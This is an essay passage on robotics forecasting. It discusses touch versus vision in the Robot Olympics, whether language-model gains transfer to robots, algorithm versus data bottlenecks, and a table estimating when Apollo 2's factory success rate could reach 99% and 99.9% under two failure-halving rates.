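Robot forecasts are harder to check because they seldom specify a test, a score and a date, but a few expectations have been tested. For example, the designer of the Robot Olympics expected robots to need a sense of touch for two tasks that they then did by sight. The designer had wrongly inferred what a robot needs from what a person uses. Touch may still be necessary for reliable work, since those robots succeeded only about half the time across the challenges.

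In an essay, ameliakmichael expected better general models to do little for robotics, reasoning from small language models inside a robot's controller. The gains since then, so far mostly in simulation, have come from large models that write programs and call tools. An argument that transfer is limited may therefore hold only for some interfaces.

Patel thinks robots lack a good learning algorithm, whereas the usual view is that they lack data. With a little practice, a person can do useful work by steering existing robots remotely, so the hardware is good enough for many jobs. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would need little robot data. On this view, the thousands of hours recorded in people's homes make up for a poor algorithm, and a better one could abruptly shorten the forecast. That is possible, but nobody knows when such an algorithm will arrive.

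Without one, much depends on how fast reliability improves. To match the warehouse robots in Epoch AI's review, Apollo 2 would have to raise its 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz to more than 99%. It would have to halve its failures twice to reach 99%, and a little more than five times to reach 99.9%. The table shows how long this would take at the two rates METR found:

| Target | If failures halve every 4 months, as in fast-moving software | If they halve every 20 months, as in Tesla's self-driving |
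|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8 months | 3.3 years |
| 99.9% | 21 months | 8.9 years |

Factory robots may follow neither rate. A fixed station is far simpler than a public road, but a factory robot can't practise as millions of copies as easily as a coding agent can. The self-driving figure also comes from one company's product. Still, choosing between the two observed rates changes the forecast wait for a dependable robot by about seven years, more than most arguments about its starting level would.
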